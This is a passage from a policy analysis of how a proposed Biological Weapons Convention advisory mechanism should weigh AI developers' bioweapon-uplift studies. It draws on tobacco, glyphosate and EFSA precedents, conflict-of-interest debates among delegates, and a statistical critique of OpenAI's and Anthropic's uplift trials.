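The guidelines are equally strict about governments' ties to the industry. Governments should not let anyone who works for a tobacco company, or for an organisation that furthers its interests, join a committee or advisory group that sets health policy. Officials should refuse payments and gifts from the industry. Research funding from the industry can create a conflict of interest for a government institution even if nobody promises anything in return. The same rules apply to state-owned tobacco companies. But the guidelines are not fully binding, since they encourage states to apply them as far as national law allows.

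Article 5.3 restricts the use of industry research less than its reputation suggests. Under its guidelines, governments should require information from the industry and make sure it is transparent and accurate. Nothing in the guidelines requires governments to ignore a company's data. Later decisions have continued to focus on people. In 2018, for example, the member states adopted measures to keep industry representatives out of delegations to the treaty's meetings. It was journals that refused to consider industry-funded studies.

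If the Mechanism copied Article 5.3, it would keep developers' employees off its committees, but it could still read the developers' studies and press for the data behind them. Its rules on who can take part would then be stricter than those in the 2025 draft, which lets the chairs of temporary working groups invite experts from industry.

### When refusing to read the research makes sense

Ignoring all of an industry's research means losing some findings that are true and useful. For tobacco, that loss was unusually small. Internal documents had proved that the companies deceived people for decades, so a reader couldn't assume good faith even when a particular study looked sound. The conflict of interest also had no obvious remedy. Cigarettes cause disease when people use them as intended, so a tobacco company can't protect its customers' health without losing sales.

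Scientists also had plenty of evidence without the companies. They can recruit smokers and their families, follow them for years and count the illnesses without a manufacturer's help. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, a survey of earlier reviews, drew on 16 meta-analyses covering 130 cohort studies, 159 case-control studies and 161 cross-sectional studies. The industry may have funded some of that research, but researchers outside it could have done all of it.

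For an advisory body, the availability of other evidence matters most. A court may have to hear testimony from a known liar if nobody else saw the crime. Deception and an irreconcilable conflict justify distrusting a company's study, but not discarding it when nobody else can produce the same information.

### Are AI developers like tobacco companies?

Abdalla and Abdalla make the fullest case for the comparison with tobacco companies. They examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Among the 149 whose funding they could determine, 52% had received money directly from large technology companies, a group that included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 58% had received such money, and 32 had some financial tie to the companies, counting past jobs and graduate funding.

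These figures suggest that working at a university doesn't guarantee independence. They are weaker evidence that the companies target their critics, because by the paper's counts, 58% of all the professors who worked on AI had direct company funding, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. The funding of another 118 professors was unknown. The data also stop in 2020 and cover computer scientists, so they provide little evidence about the biologists who might run an uplift study or sit on the Mechanism.

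Abdalla and Abdalla also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain topics. But they do not claim that technology companies are deliberately trying to influence academia, because they can't prove it. They point out that only litigation revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, and that no comparable lawsuits have opened the technology companies' files. Someone judging the Council for Tobacco Research by its public record in 1975 would have had much the same difficulty. The lack of proof against AI developers is therefore only modest evidence that they are honest, though a reviewer can't treat deception as proven either.

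Some developers have also published findings that seem to go against their interest. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, released a model under stricter and more expensive safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took a similar precaution with a new product that July. Tobacco companies kept their comparable findings private. But an alarming result can also advertise a model's abilities, and both AI companies went ahead with their releases, so these announcements hurt them less than admitting that cigarettes cause cancer would have hurt a tobacco company in 1954.

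AI developers also have a less complete conflict of interest than tobacco companies had. Hardly any of a developer's revenue depends on helping people make weapons, so it can block dangerous biology requests and still sell its model to programmers, lawyers and most biologists. The cost of safeguards is a good reason to distrust a reassuring result, but it doesn't threaten the whole business. Publishers of open-weight models are closer to the tobacco companies' position because they lose control of a model once they release it.

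The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the availability of other evidence. Outsiders can run uplift studies on models already on sale, but they generally need the developer's help to test a helpful-only or unreleased model. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. If the Mechanism refused to read developers' studies, it would lose information that nobody else could supply about the most capable models.

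On current evidence, the Mechanism shouldn't exclude developers' studies as a class. If one developer turned out to have hidden an alarming result, the Mechanism could stop relying on that company's unverified claims without punishing the others. The tobacco documents, by contrast, implicated several companies acting together.

If the Mechanism treats a developer's evidence as indispensable, a company could make itself impossible to exclude by refusing to let anyone else test its models. Its studies would then be the only ones available, but that would not make them more trustworthy. Abdalla and Abdalla think legislation could force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. If governments passed such laws, the Mechanism would need the developers' own studies much less and could be stricter about them.

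## How international bodies treat interested experts and company studies

International bodies usually have detailed rules about conflicts of interest among their own experts and much less detailed rules about company research. The Biological Weapons Convention is heading the same way. On 18 August 2026, delegates in Geneva argued at length over whether the Advisory Mechanism's experts should declare conflicts of interest, but none proposed a rule for studies whose authors have such conflicts.

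### From dismissal to a single form

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 had fairly full rules on members' conflicts of interest. Under Rule 6, a member would immediately tell the chair about any conflict that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it, and the chair would inform all the other members. The chair could then ask the person to stay out of a particular activity or the whole matter. Members and states could also report someone else's conflict to the chair and the two vice-chairs. If they couldn't settle a case, it could go to a meeting of the member states.

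The draft's code of conduct required members to be honest and impartial and to give no interest preferential treatment. Under Rule 9, if a member broke the code, the chair would first try to resolve the matter with that person and, if necessary, with the government that had nominated them. The chair and vice-chairs could then suspend or dismiss the member. The code didn't mention false disclosures, but hiding a stake in a company under review would presumably have counted as dishonest.

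The draft needed such rules because the Reporting Committee would include members from "biological industry companies", as well as from universities, research institutions and military organisations. An AI developer doesn't obviously count as a biological industry company, but a drug company that has built its research around a developer's model could also have a lot at stake.

A developer's own staff could more easily take part as guests than as members. Rule 6 applied only to members, so industry experts invited by the chair of a temporary working group would not have had to disclose anything. Neither would observers, who could submit written views.

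By August 2026, delegates were arguing over a much shorter provision, paragraph 39. Under it, each member of the Reporting Committee or a temporary working group should give the treaty's secretariat a statement of conflicts of interest if any activity could affect their impartiality or appear to. The paragraph did not provide for recusal, reports by third parties or dismissal. Germany's delegate recalled that negotiators had deleted earlier language on consequences, which may have included Rules 6 and 9.

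Paragraph 39 is also narrower than Rule 6 in who and what it covers. It omits the larger Review Group and refers to activities, whereas Rule 6 covered any conflict. Owning shares isn't obviously an activity, even though the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Meyer, used shares in a large biological company as his example. The United Arab Emirates found the wording unclear and wanted the paragraph to cover any clear or possible conflict, which would solve this problem.

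### What delegates wanted instead

The United Nations transcript of the debate is an unofficial record produced by speech-recognition software, so the positions below are paraphrased. Meyer repeatedly asked who would be to blame if an expert hid a conflict of interest, the expert or the government that nominated them. He explained that Brazil's foreign ministry requires similar declarations from its ambassadors and punishes false ones, but that the Mechanism would have no such power.

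Cuba argued that states had no way to verify the statements and that another paragraph already covered the experts' independence. A small secretariat couldn't investigate everyone's finances, but a statement can be useful without routine checks. There is often public evidence of jobs, patents, grants and directorships, and colleagues tend to know about them. An expert who wouldn't volunteer a consultancy may also hesitate to deny it in writing.

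In CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie notes that he has had to make declarations of interest himself as a member of advisory committees. Experts take the process seriously because an inaccurate declaration could damage their reputation and jeopardise future roles and funding. This deterrent would be weaker for someone whose future funding comes from the company concerned.

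The United Kingdom answered Meyer most directly, suggesting that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who had filed an incomplete or inaccurate statement. This would penalise the expert rather than the government, through the loss of a seat, which is the only thing the Mechanism can take away. The seat need not stay empty for long, since delegates agreed later that week on a way to replace members mid-term. The weakness is that a single person would decide, though under the 2025 draft the chair could at least appoint a panel to look into a case first.

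India wanted the statement to be a voluntary gesture of good faith, and didn't want anyone disqualified for not filing it. Suppose 5 of the Reporting Committee's 25 members have a stake in an AI developer. One of the five declares it, and 18 of the other 20 members file statements that they have no conflict. Four of the six members who filed nothing have a stake, but under India's proposal nobody could disqualify them for not filing. Panama objected that a voluntary declaration could undermine the Mechanism.

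The original wording has a milder version of this problem. Only members with something to declare would have to file, so a missing statement could mean that a member has no conflict, forgot to declare one or is hiding one. Requiring every member to file, even those with nothing to declare, would be better than either rule.

France proposed that experts declare their interests before their appointment, so that states could check for conflicts and perhaps reconsider. Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout the term, because conflicts can arise later. Both additions would take little work. Peru's matters more for AI, because states would assign topics after choosing the experts. A virologist's shares in an AI company might not matter in the year she is appointed but become a serious problem two years later, when the committee takes up an uplift study by that company. She should declare them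 again when the topic comes up.

The United States favoured disclosure but didn't think a disclosed conflict should disqualify an adviser. Its delegate pointed out that someone with no conflict might also have less valuable experience, and that states could take an adviser's background into account. Australia made a similar point, adding that the Mechanism could adopt measures to manage a conflict. This approach is reasonable for uplift studies, since many of the people who know how to run one have worked for a developer or received funding from one. A committee without any of them might not notice that a study's participants had too little practice with the model.

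Disclosure alone may do less than the United States hopes, though. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A laboratory game differs greatly from an expert committee, but the experiment is a good reason to combine disclosure with some limit on what the conflicted person does.

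Canada's delegate compared the disclosure statements to those at the end of scientific papers, which readers see. But neither Rule 6 nor paragraph 39 would require the Mechanism to publish its members' conflicts alongside its findings. Under Rule 6, only the chair and the other members would have learned of a conflict, and under paragraph 39 the statement goes to the secretariat. The governments receiving the advice might therefore never see the information that the United States wanted them to weigh.

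Delegates don't appear to have settled any of this. CBW Events reported that the questions remained unresolved that day, and its reports on the rest of the session don't list paragraph 39 among those agreed. Pakistan, which led the small group on the Mechanism, brought four other paragraphs to the closing meeting on 21 August, according to the United Nations transcript. The latest draft, the seventh revision of 27 August, therefore probably leaves paragraph 39 open for the December session.

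### When the nominating state is home to the developer

Russia wanted to drop paragraph 39 because it thought a government's responsibility for the experts it nominates was enough of a guarantee. It was willing to consider making the absence of conflicts of interest one of the criteria governments use to choose nominees.

A government's nomination offers some protection. The government may know things about the expert that a secretariat in Geneva could never find out, and it would be embarrassed if its nominee turned out to be working secretly for a company. Italy thought this political embarrassment was a significant safeguard in itself, but it only works when the government would mind its nominee working for the company.

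Suppose the committee is reviewing an uplift study by a company based in the nominating state. The company may be one of the country's most valuable firms and a supplier to its armed forces. The government would then have reasons to prefer a reassuring result, and it may choose an expert who shares its outlook, even if both act honestly. The nomination shows that the government trusts the expert, but it gives other governments little reason to. Russia's guarantee is therefore weakest for the few countries that are home to leading developers, and those countries also have many of the best-qualified candidates.

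Nominees from other countries may not be neutral either. A government whose companies compete with the developer might welcome an alarming result, particularly if it could justify restrictions on the developer's model. Paragraph 39 wouldn't reveal these interests, because they belong to the government, not the expert. A committee can only reduce their influence, by including members from many countries and explaining its reasoning in enough detail for others to check.

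Russia also worried that states could use groundless accusations to block the experts' work, which is a stronger argument. A well-timed challenge to one member could waste much of the Reporting Committee's six days a year. The 2025 draft was vulnerable to this tactic because any state could report any member, and an unsettled dispute could go to a political meeting. One remedy would be to let anyone submit evidence of a conflict of interest but have the chair and vice-chairs decide, with the expert continuing to work until they do.

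### The chemical weapons board, the UN's AI panel and IARC

Poland's delegate answered Russia's worry by saying that the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has similar language on conflicts of interest in its terms of reference. In the delegate's experience, no state had abused that language to attack a member's impartiality. The board's rules also invite members to report a colleague's potential conflict. India was less sure and mentioned concerns that experience under the chemical weapons treaty had politicised the issue, but neither delegate described a case.

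Panama cited an existing rule, apparently from the same board, under which a member with a conflict of interest abstains from the affected activity or withdraws from the work altogether. If Panama and Poland described the rules correctly, the board already has most of what Rule 6 would have given the Mechanism. Poland called paragraph 39 very modest by comparison.

The two bodies differ in who enforces the rules. The OPCW's Director-General appoints the board's members from candidates nominated by states, and can deal with a problem without calling a conference. The Biological Weapons Convention has no director-general, only a small secretariat. Under the 2025 draft, member states would choose both the committee and its chair, so anyone who disciplined a member would also depend on states for their position.

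The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

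That cap would be useful for the Mechanism because a limit of two of the 40 seats would keep any company to at most 5% of the panel, regardless of what its employees disclosed. The 2025 draft for the Mechanism includes a goal of fair geographical spread on the Reporting Committee but no limit on members from a single employer.

IARC, the cancer agency, has the most practical way of using experts with conflicts of interest. The experts who write its evaluations must not have a conflict. IARC may also bring in "invited specialists", who have a conflict but know something the group needs. They can join the discussion, but they can't chair a meeting, write the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. Companies can send observers, who also take no part in the evaluation.

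This arrangement would suit a temporary working group on AI. A scientist who had run a developer's uplift study could explain how the company recruited participants and why it stopped the experiment when it did, then leave the conclusions to others. The Mechanism would keep the expertise that the United States wanted, and restricting the scientist's role would limit the influence of a conflict of interest in some ways that disclosure can't. The duty to disclose would have to cover invited guests as well as members.

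### Two verdicts on glyphosate

None of these rules determines how a committee should treat a company's data. That treatment can matter a lot, as it did in the dispute over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015, IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

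The two organisations had different rules on evidence. IARC considers studies in the open scientific literature and publicly available government reports, so that anyone can check its work. EFSA also considered unpublished studies that pesticide companies had commissioned to support their applications, as EU law requires. EFSA said its conclusion differed from IARC's partly because it had assessed studies that IARC had not.

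Another explanation commentators often give is that IARC assesses hazard while regulators assess risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions. Risk also depends on people's exposure to the hazard. A shark is a hazard, but it poses no risk to someone who stays on the beach. IARC tries to establish whether a substance can cause cancer, without estimating how many cancers it causes at the doses people usually receive.

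This distinction explains some of the apparent conflict. In 2016, the joint pesticide panel of the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. That conclusion is compatible with IARC's, because a substance could cause cancer in farm workers who spray it for years and still be harmless to people who eat traces of it on bread.

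The distinction between hazard and risk can't explain EFSA's conclusion. EFSA assessed risk and set a limit for daily intake, but its finding on cancer was about hazard. The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies chemicals by hazard alone, also decided in 2017 that the evidence didn't justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Both agencies disagreed with IARC on much the same question.

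Still, EFSA's conclusion was about glyphosate itself, while IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers that contain other chemicals. Some of those products had shown signs of damaging DNA, and EFSA thought the other ingredients might be responsible. A person spraying a field is exposed to the whole product, but a regulator deciding whether to approve glyphosate has reason to assess it separately.

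The organisations also interpreted some of the same evidence differently. One important experiment was a mouse study that Monsanto submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the 1980s. IARC could use it because the EPA's reports on it were public. Pathologists who re-examined the tissue found kidney tumours in 1 of 49 male mice given no glyphosate, 0 of 49 at the lowest dose, 1 of 50 at the middle dose and 3 of 50 at the highest.

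A test for whether tumours become more common as the dose rises gives a one-sided p-value of 0.034 for these figures, below the usual 5% threshold. Comparing only the highest dose with the untreated mice gives about 0.32, well above it. IARC gave weight to the trend. The German authorities, who prepared the assessment for EFSA, acknowledged the trend but discounted it, partly because tumour rates were within the range seen in untreated mice in other experiments and the highest dose was very large. Both sides had the company's data, so admitting or excluding company research made no difference to this part of the dispute.

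Comparing IARC with the EPA, which used company studies and also reached a reassuring conclusion, makes the effect of the admission rules easier to see. Benbrook (2019) compared the tests for genetic damage listed by the two agencies. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which were negative. IARC relied mostly on published studies, and 83 of the 118 it listed (70%) were positive. Benbrook had been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, so he had a conflict of interest too, though readers can check his counts against the agencies' tables.

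These percentages don't show which set of studies was more accurate. The company studies mostly tested pure glyphosate, while many of the published ones tested commercial products. Journals may also prefer positive results. But if a committee had admitted only one of the two sets, that choice would have largely decided its conclusion.

IARC's own case against glyphosate rested partly on Monsanto's mouse study. Publication doesn't guarantee independence. In 2025, a journal retracted an influential 2000 review that had found glyphosate safe, citing concerns that Monsanto employees had helped write it without being credited.

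IARC's rule would also be hard to apply to uplift studies. IARC would consider a company's rodent experiments as long as the company had described them in a public document, but it set several aside because a published summary gave too little detail to evaluate them. A developer's system card (its report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards) is public, but it may omit details of method for safety reasons, as published uplift studies often do. A strict version of IARC's rule could therefore exclude much of the evidence, including independent studies that omit details for the same reasons.

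The difference between hazard and risk has a close parallel in AI testing. Testing a helpful-only model, with experts drawing out its best performance, is closer to assessing hazard, because it measures what the model could do for someone under favourable conditions. Testing the product on sale, with its filters and account checks in place, is closer to assessing risk, though it is still incomplete because it doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or succeed at the other steps involved.

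Two committees could therefore agree on every result in a system card and still publish opposite headline conclusions. The Mechanism could avoid a dispute like the one over glyphosate by stating which question it is answering and which version of the model it is discussing.

### Europe's answer to hidden company studies

The glyphosate dispute led the European Union to change its rules. In 2017, more than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate. The petition also called for regulators to use only published studies commissioned by public authorities instead of pesticide companies. The European Commission rejected this second demand, partly because taxpayers would have to pay for research that companies need to sell their products. It instead proposed making the companies' research much harder to hide.

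In March 2019, the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had been wrong to refuse access to parts of the glyphosate studies. The new law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, passed that June and has applied since March 2021.

A company that commissions a study to support an application must now notify EFSA without delay, giving the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. The laboratory must notify EFSA as well, so a company can't easily drop a study from the record on its own. When the company applies for approval, officials can compare the studies it has submitted with the notifications.

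If a company's application relies on a study that it didn't notify EFSA about, or leaves out one that it did, the application is invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can correct the omission and apply again, but EFSA won't begin the assessment for another six months, a delay that can be expensive for a company waiting to sell a product.

EFSA publishes the studies that support an application, apart from confidential details such as how the company makes the product. Outsiders can then comment and point to other relevant research. In exceptional cases, when there is serious controversy or the results conflict, the Commission can also ask EFSA to order its own publicly funded study, so someone other than the company can repeat an important experiment.

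A similar notification duty for AI developers would make selective publication easier to spot, because a reviewer who knew that five uplift studies had started would ask about any that were not published. But the company would still choose the laboratory, pay for the work and control much of the design, and a notified study can still have a poor comparison group.

The law works because companies can't sell a pesticide in the European Union without approval. EFSA can refuse to assess an incomplete application, so it doesn't have to persuade companies to reveal their studies. The Advisory Mechanism wouldn't approve products, so a developer would lose no sales by ignoring it. States could pass similar laws and let the Mechanism see the resulting lists, but a rule in the Mechanism's terms of reference would bind only the Mechanism.

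### The International AI Safety Report's practice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest example of an international scientific review that uses AI developers' evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Like the proposed Mechanism, it reviews existing research and can't compel companies to provide data.

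The report includes developers' work. For example, it describes the extra safeguards that several companies added to new models in 2025 as a precaution against biological misuse. A company's own documents are a good source for what it decided and its stated reasons, but they are weaker evidence of how much the models would help with such misuse. A review can accept that a developer couldn't rule out a danger without accepting any particular estimate of it.

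The report marks work from AI companies with an asterisk in its reference list. This takes little effort and lets a reader see at a glance whether a claim depends entirely on developers' work. But the asterisk is based on where the authors work and who published the research, not on who controlled it. A university study that a developer paid for and helped design could appear without an asterisk, while a company scientist's careful account of her employer's failures would have one. Readers also can't tell from an asterisk how much to discount a study.

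The report's criteria for choosing sources don't fill that gap, because none of them concerns who controlled a study or whether the same team ran others that it didn't publish. The 2025 edition's signs of a good source included an original contribution, a clear description of the methods, a frank account of the limitations and a fair treatment of objections. These standards are sensible for a field in which much of the research hasn't been peer reviewed, but a company study can meet all of them, just as company drug trials do well on quality scales.

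Developers' staff and other outside reviewers also commented on drafts of the report, but the independent experts who wrote it had the final say over its content. IARC treats invited specialists similarly. This lets a developer correct a misreading of its experiment without deciding what the review concludes from it.

### What the Mechanism's drafts leave out

The October 2025 draft doesn't specify how the Mechanism's experts should treat a company's study or what counts as evidence. It has no equivalent of IARC's requirement that evidence be public or of the *International AI Safety Report*'s asterisks. It also doesn't require the experts to state who ran or paid for the research they cite. None of the changes that CBW Events reported from the August 2026 session would add such a rule.

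The omission would matter most if a developer offered its results in confidence. Under the BWC Working Group's draft, the experts would deliberate in closed sessions and could have to give assurances of confidentiality, so a company might show them details that it wouldn't publish. That could be valuable, because some of those details would be dangerous to make public. But the draft doesn't settle whether the experts could base a finding on material that member states couldn't see. The experts would have to either ignore the best information they had or ask nearly 190 governments to accept a finding they couldn't check, and EFSA ended up in court over a similar problem.

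States wouldn't have to solve this in December. Rule 10 of the 2025 draft would let them amend the Mechanism's regulations later, including on the Mechanism's own recommendation. If that rule survives, the experts could propose standards for company evidence after starting work. They would be wise to do so before reviewing a particular company's study, because once a study was under review, every government would know which result it wanted the standards to produce.

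## Uplift experiments run by the developers

Any standards the Mechanism's experts write for company evidence will apply to few experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the best-documented ones. In *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, checked seven companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial. It listed none for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or OpenAI. OpenAI's main experiment presumably didn't count because it was 18 months old by then and had tested a much older model.

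### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI described that experiment in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person had up to five hours to answer five written questions, one about each stage of creating a biological threat.

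Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the questions and the marking scheme. Its staff marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than those without it. For the students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. GPT-4 didn't save either group time. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

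OpenAI made uplift easier to find by training participants to use GPT-4 well and giving the biologists a helpful-only version. But GPT-4 had no browsing or data analysis tools, and the students used the standard version, both of which made uplift harder to find. The standard version refused requests in about 10% of the students' conversations, and the helpful-only version did so in 1% of the biologists'. The biologists' larger gain may therefore have come from their version of the model rather than from their expertise.

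Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. A person who went wrong at the start and then got everything else right therefore scored about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 helped mainly with the later steps, much of that help would not have shown up in the scores.

### The disputed correction

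OpenAI tested both groups on five tasks, using five measures for each, which makes 50 comparisons. A few of these were likely to look significant by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold by dividing the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. None of the results were significant after the correction. In a footnote, however, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

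Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the result in the footnote was the important one. The statistical correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no particular hypothesis and report whichever one works. The main question in OpenAI's experiment was obviously whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. Marcus thought the company had probably made an honest mistake that led it to underreport the risk.

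Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects much easier to miss. Suppose a model raises scores by half a standard deviation, and a researcher compares 25 people who have access to it with 25 who don't. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the improvement a little over half the time. After a correction for ten comparisons, it would detect the improvement only about one time in five.

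Marcus was right about the main test, but some of his other arguments overstate the result. On each of the five tasks, more biologists with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did every task, so the results aren't independent, as coin flips are. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, all five results would favour it. He also pointed to a task on which 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached the high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

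A preregistered plan naming one main test would have prevented most of this argument. OpenAI doesn't mention such a plan in its account, so readers can't tell whether it chose its analysis before or after seeing the scores. The markers were outsiders who didn't know which answers came from which group, but that wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from choosing its analysis after the marking.

OpenAI's conclusion would have been too strong even if the correction had been appropriate. "At most" sets an upper limit on the uplift, but OpenAI said the experiment could detect only very large effects, so it could hardly establish a low limit. OpenAI also gave a good argument against its own headline when it warned that standard significance tests guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger could be much more harmful.

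News coverage dropped most of these caveats. An AI newsletter's *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said that GPT-4 was no riskier than online search. Other coverage was suspicious of OpenAI's motives. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* quoted Gizmodo's suggestion that the company wanted to calm worried lawmakers.

Later in 2024, OpenAI reported a similar test of a newer model, GPT-4o, again using questions designed with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI rated the biological threat "Low", below the "medium" level in its safety policy. This result supported a release decision, unlike the GPT-4 experiment, which tested a model already on sale.

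### How close Claude Opus 4 came to the line

Anthropic ran a small wet-lab study in 2024 and described it in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left Claude little room to help.

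Anthropic treated this null result as weak evidence either way. It added that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people think. That suggestion is more worrying than the null result, and a company that only wanted to reassure people could have left it out. Anthropic then helped to sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Anthropic's most informative trial accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The company hired outside participants through two contractors and gave them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. One group used only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, though Anthropic didn't say whether the markers knew who had used Claude.

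The internet group scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for people using Opus 4 and 42% for those using Sonnet 4. Anthropic calculated uplift as a ratio, which was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic judged these ratios against two thresholds. Uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the first threshold, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out serious help for people with basic technical training, and released the model with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. Anthropic also considered the findings of Deloitte's specialists, who had questioned the model at length and found substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

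The trial was far too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have reached 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring zero instead of 25% would have lowered the average that much. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on each average without explaining what it represents. If it is the standard deviation among individuals, which is the interpretation that makes the trial most precise, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7.

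The upper threshold was also flawed, because no model could have reached it. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, which is short of the threshold. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The mismatch probably arose because Anthropic applied thresholds from its analysis of real-world threats to a written test. When a result falls below a company's threshold, a reviewer should check that the test could have produced a result above it.

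Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with ordinary safeguards. It had tested an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one, which would tend to understate the uplift. But Sonnet 4 would have needed a score of 70% to reach the lower threshold, so testing a somewhat more capable version probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

These ratios are also hard to compare over time. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), gives average scores from a virology trial of 0.27 without a model and 0.68 with Mythos Preview. The ratio is about 2.5, almost exactly the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. The tasks and marking differed, so the match doesn't show whether the danger grew. Comparing models within the virology trial gives better evidence of improvement. People using Mythos Preview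 made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6.

### Mythos 5 and the second threshold

By 2026, Anthropic was using two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new types.

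In June, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the general release and has extra safeguards. The company treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had with many earlier models. It did so by default, because it found it hard to be fully confident either way and had no compelling evidence that the model had not reached CB-1. A reviewer should therefore read the classification as a decision about safeguards, and give it much less weight as a measurement of how much the model helps beginners.

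Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. The strongest evidence against this decision came from an exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models, and every pair had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than all three pairs with one. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

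With only six pairs, luck could plausibly explain the result. If the ranking had been random, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The exercise also had no pairs working without the model, so it couldn't show that the specialists would have won without it. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it, but nobody tested that estimate.

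In another test, which Anthropic called an uplift trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though every plan had critical gaps when examined. Anthropic described no comparison group for this test, so it isn't an uplift study in the usual sense, and the reported uplift was mostly the participants' own impression. Anthropic also reported significant uplift in a chemical trial that did have a comparison group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet.

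Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new, and it often carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. The company also gave less weight to impressive results in short tests, because AI tends to do worse in real work. This discount seems reasonable, but Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations did not capture the gap between short tests and real work. Like OpenAI's correction two years earlier, the discount was an analyst's choice that made the official finding more reassuring.

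The wording of the threshold also mattered. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially improve the team's chances of developing a new biological weapon. But the CB-2 threshold is based on whether a model can replace rare experts, so a model can help experts a great deal without meeting it. On the same evidence, Mythos 5 would probably have met a threshold based on speeding up expert teams.

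### Later findings and revised figures

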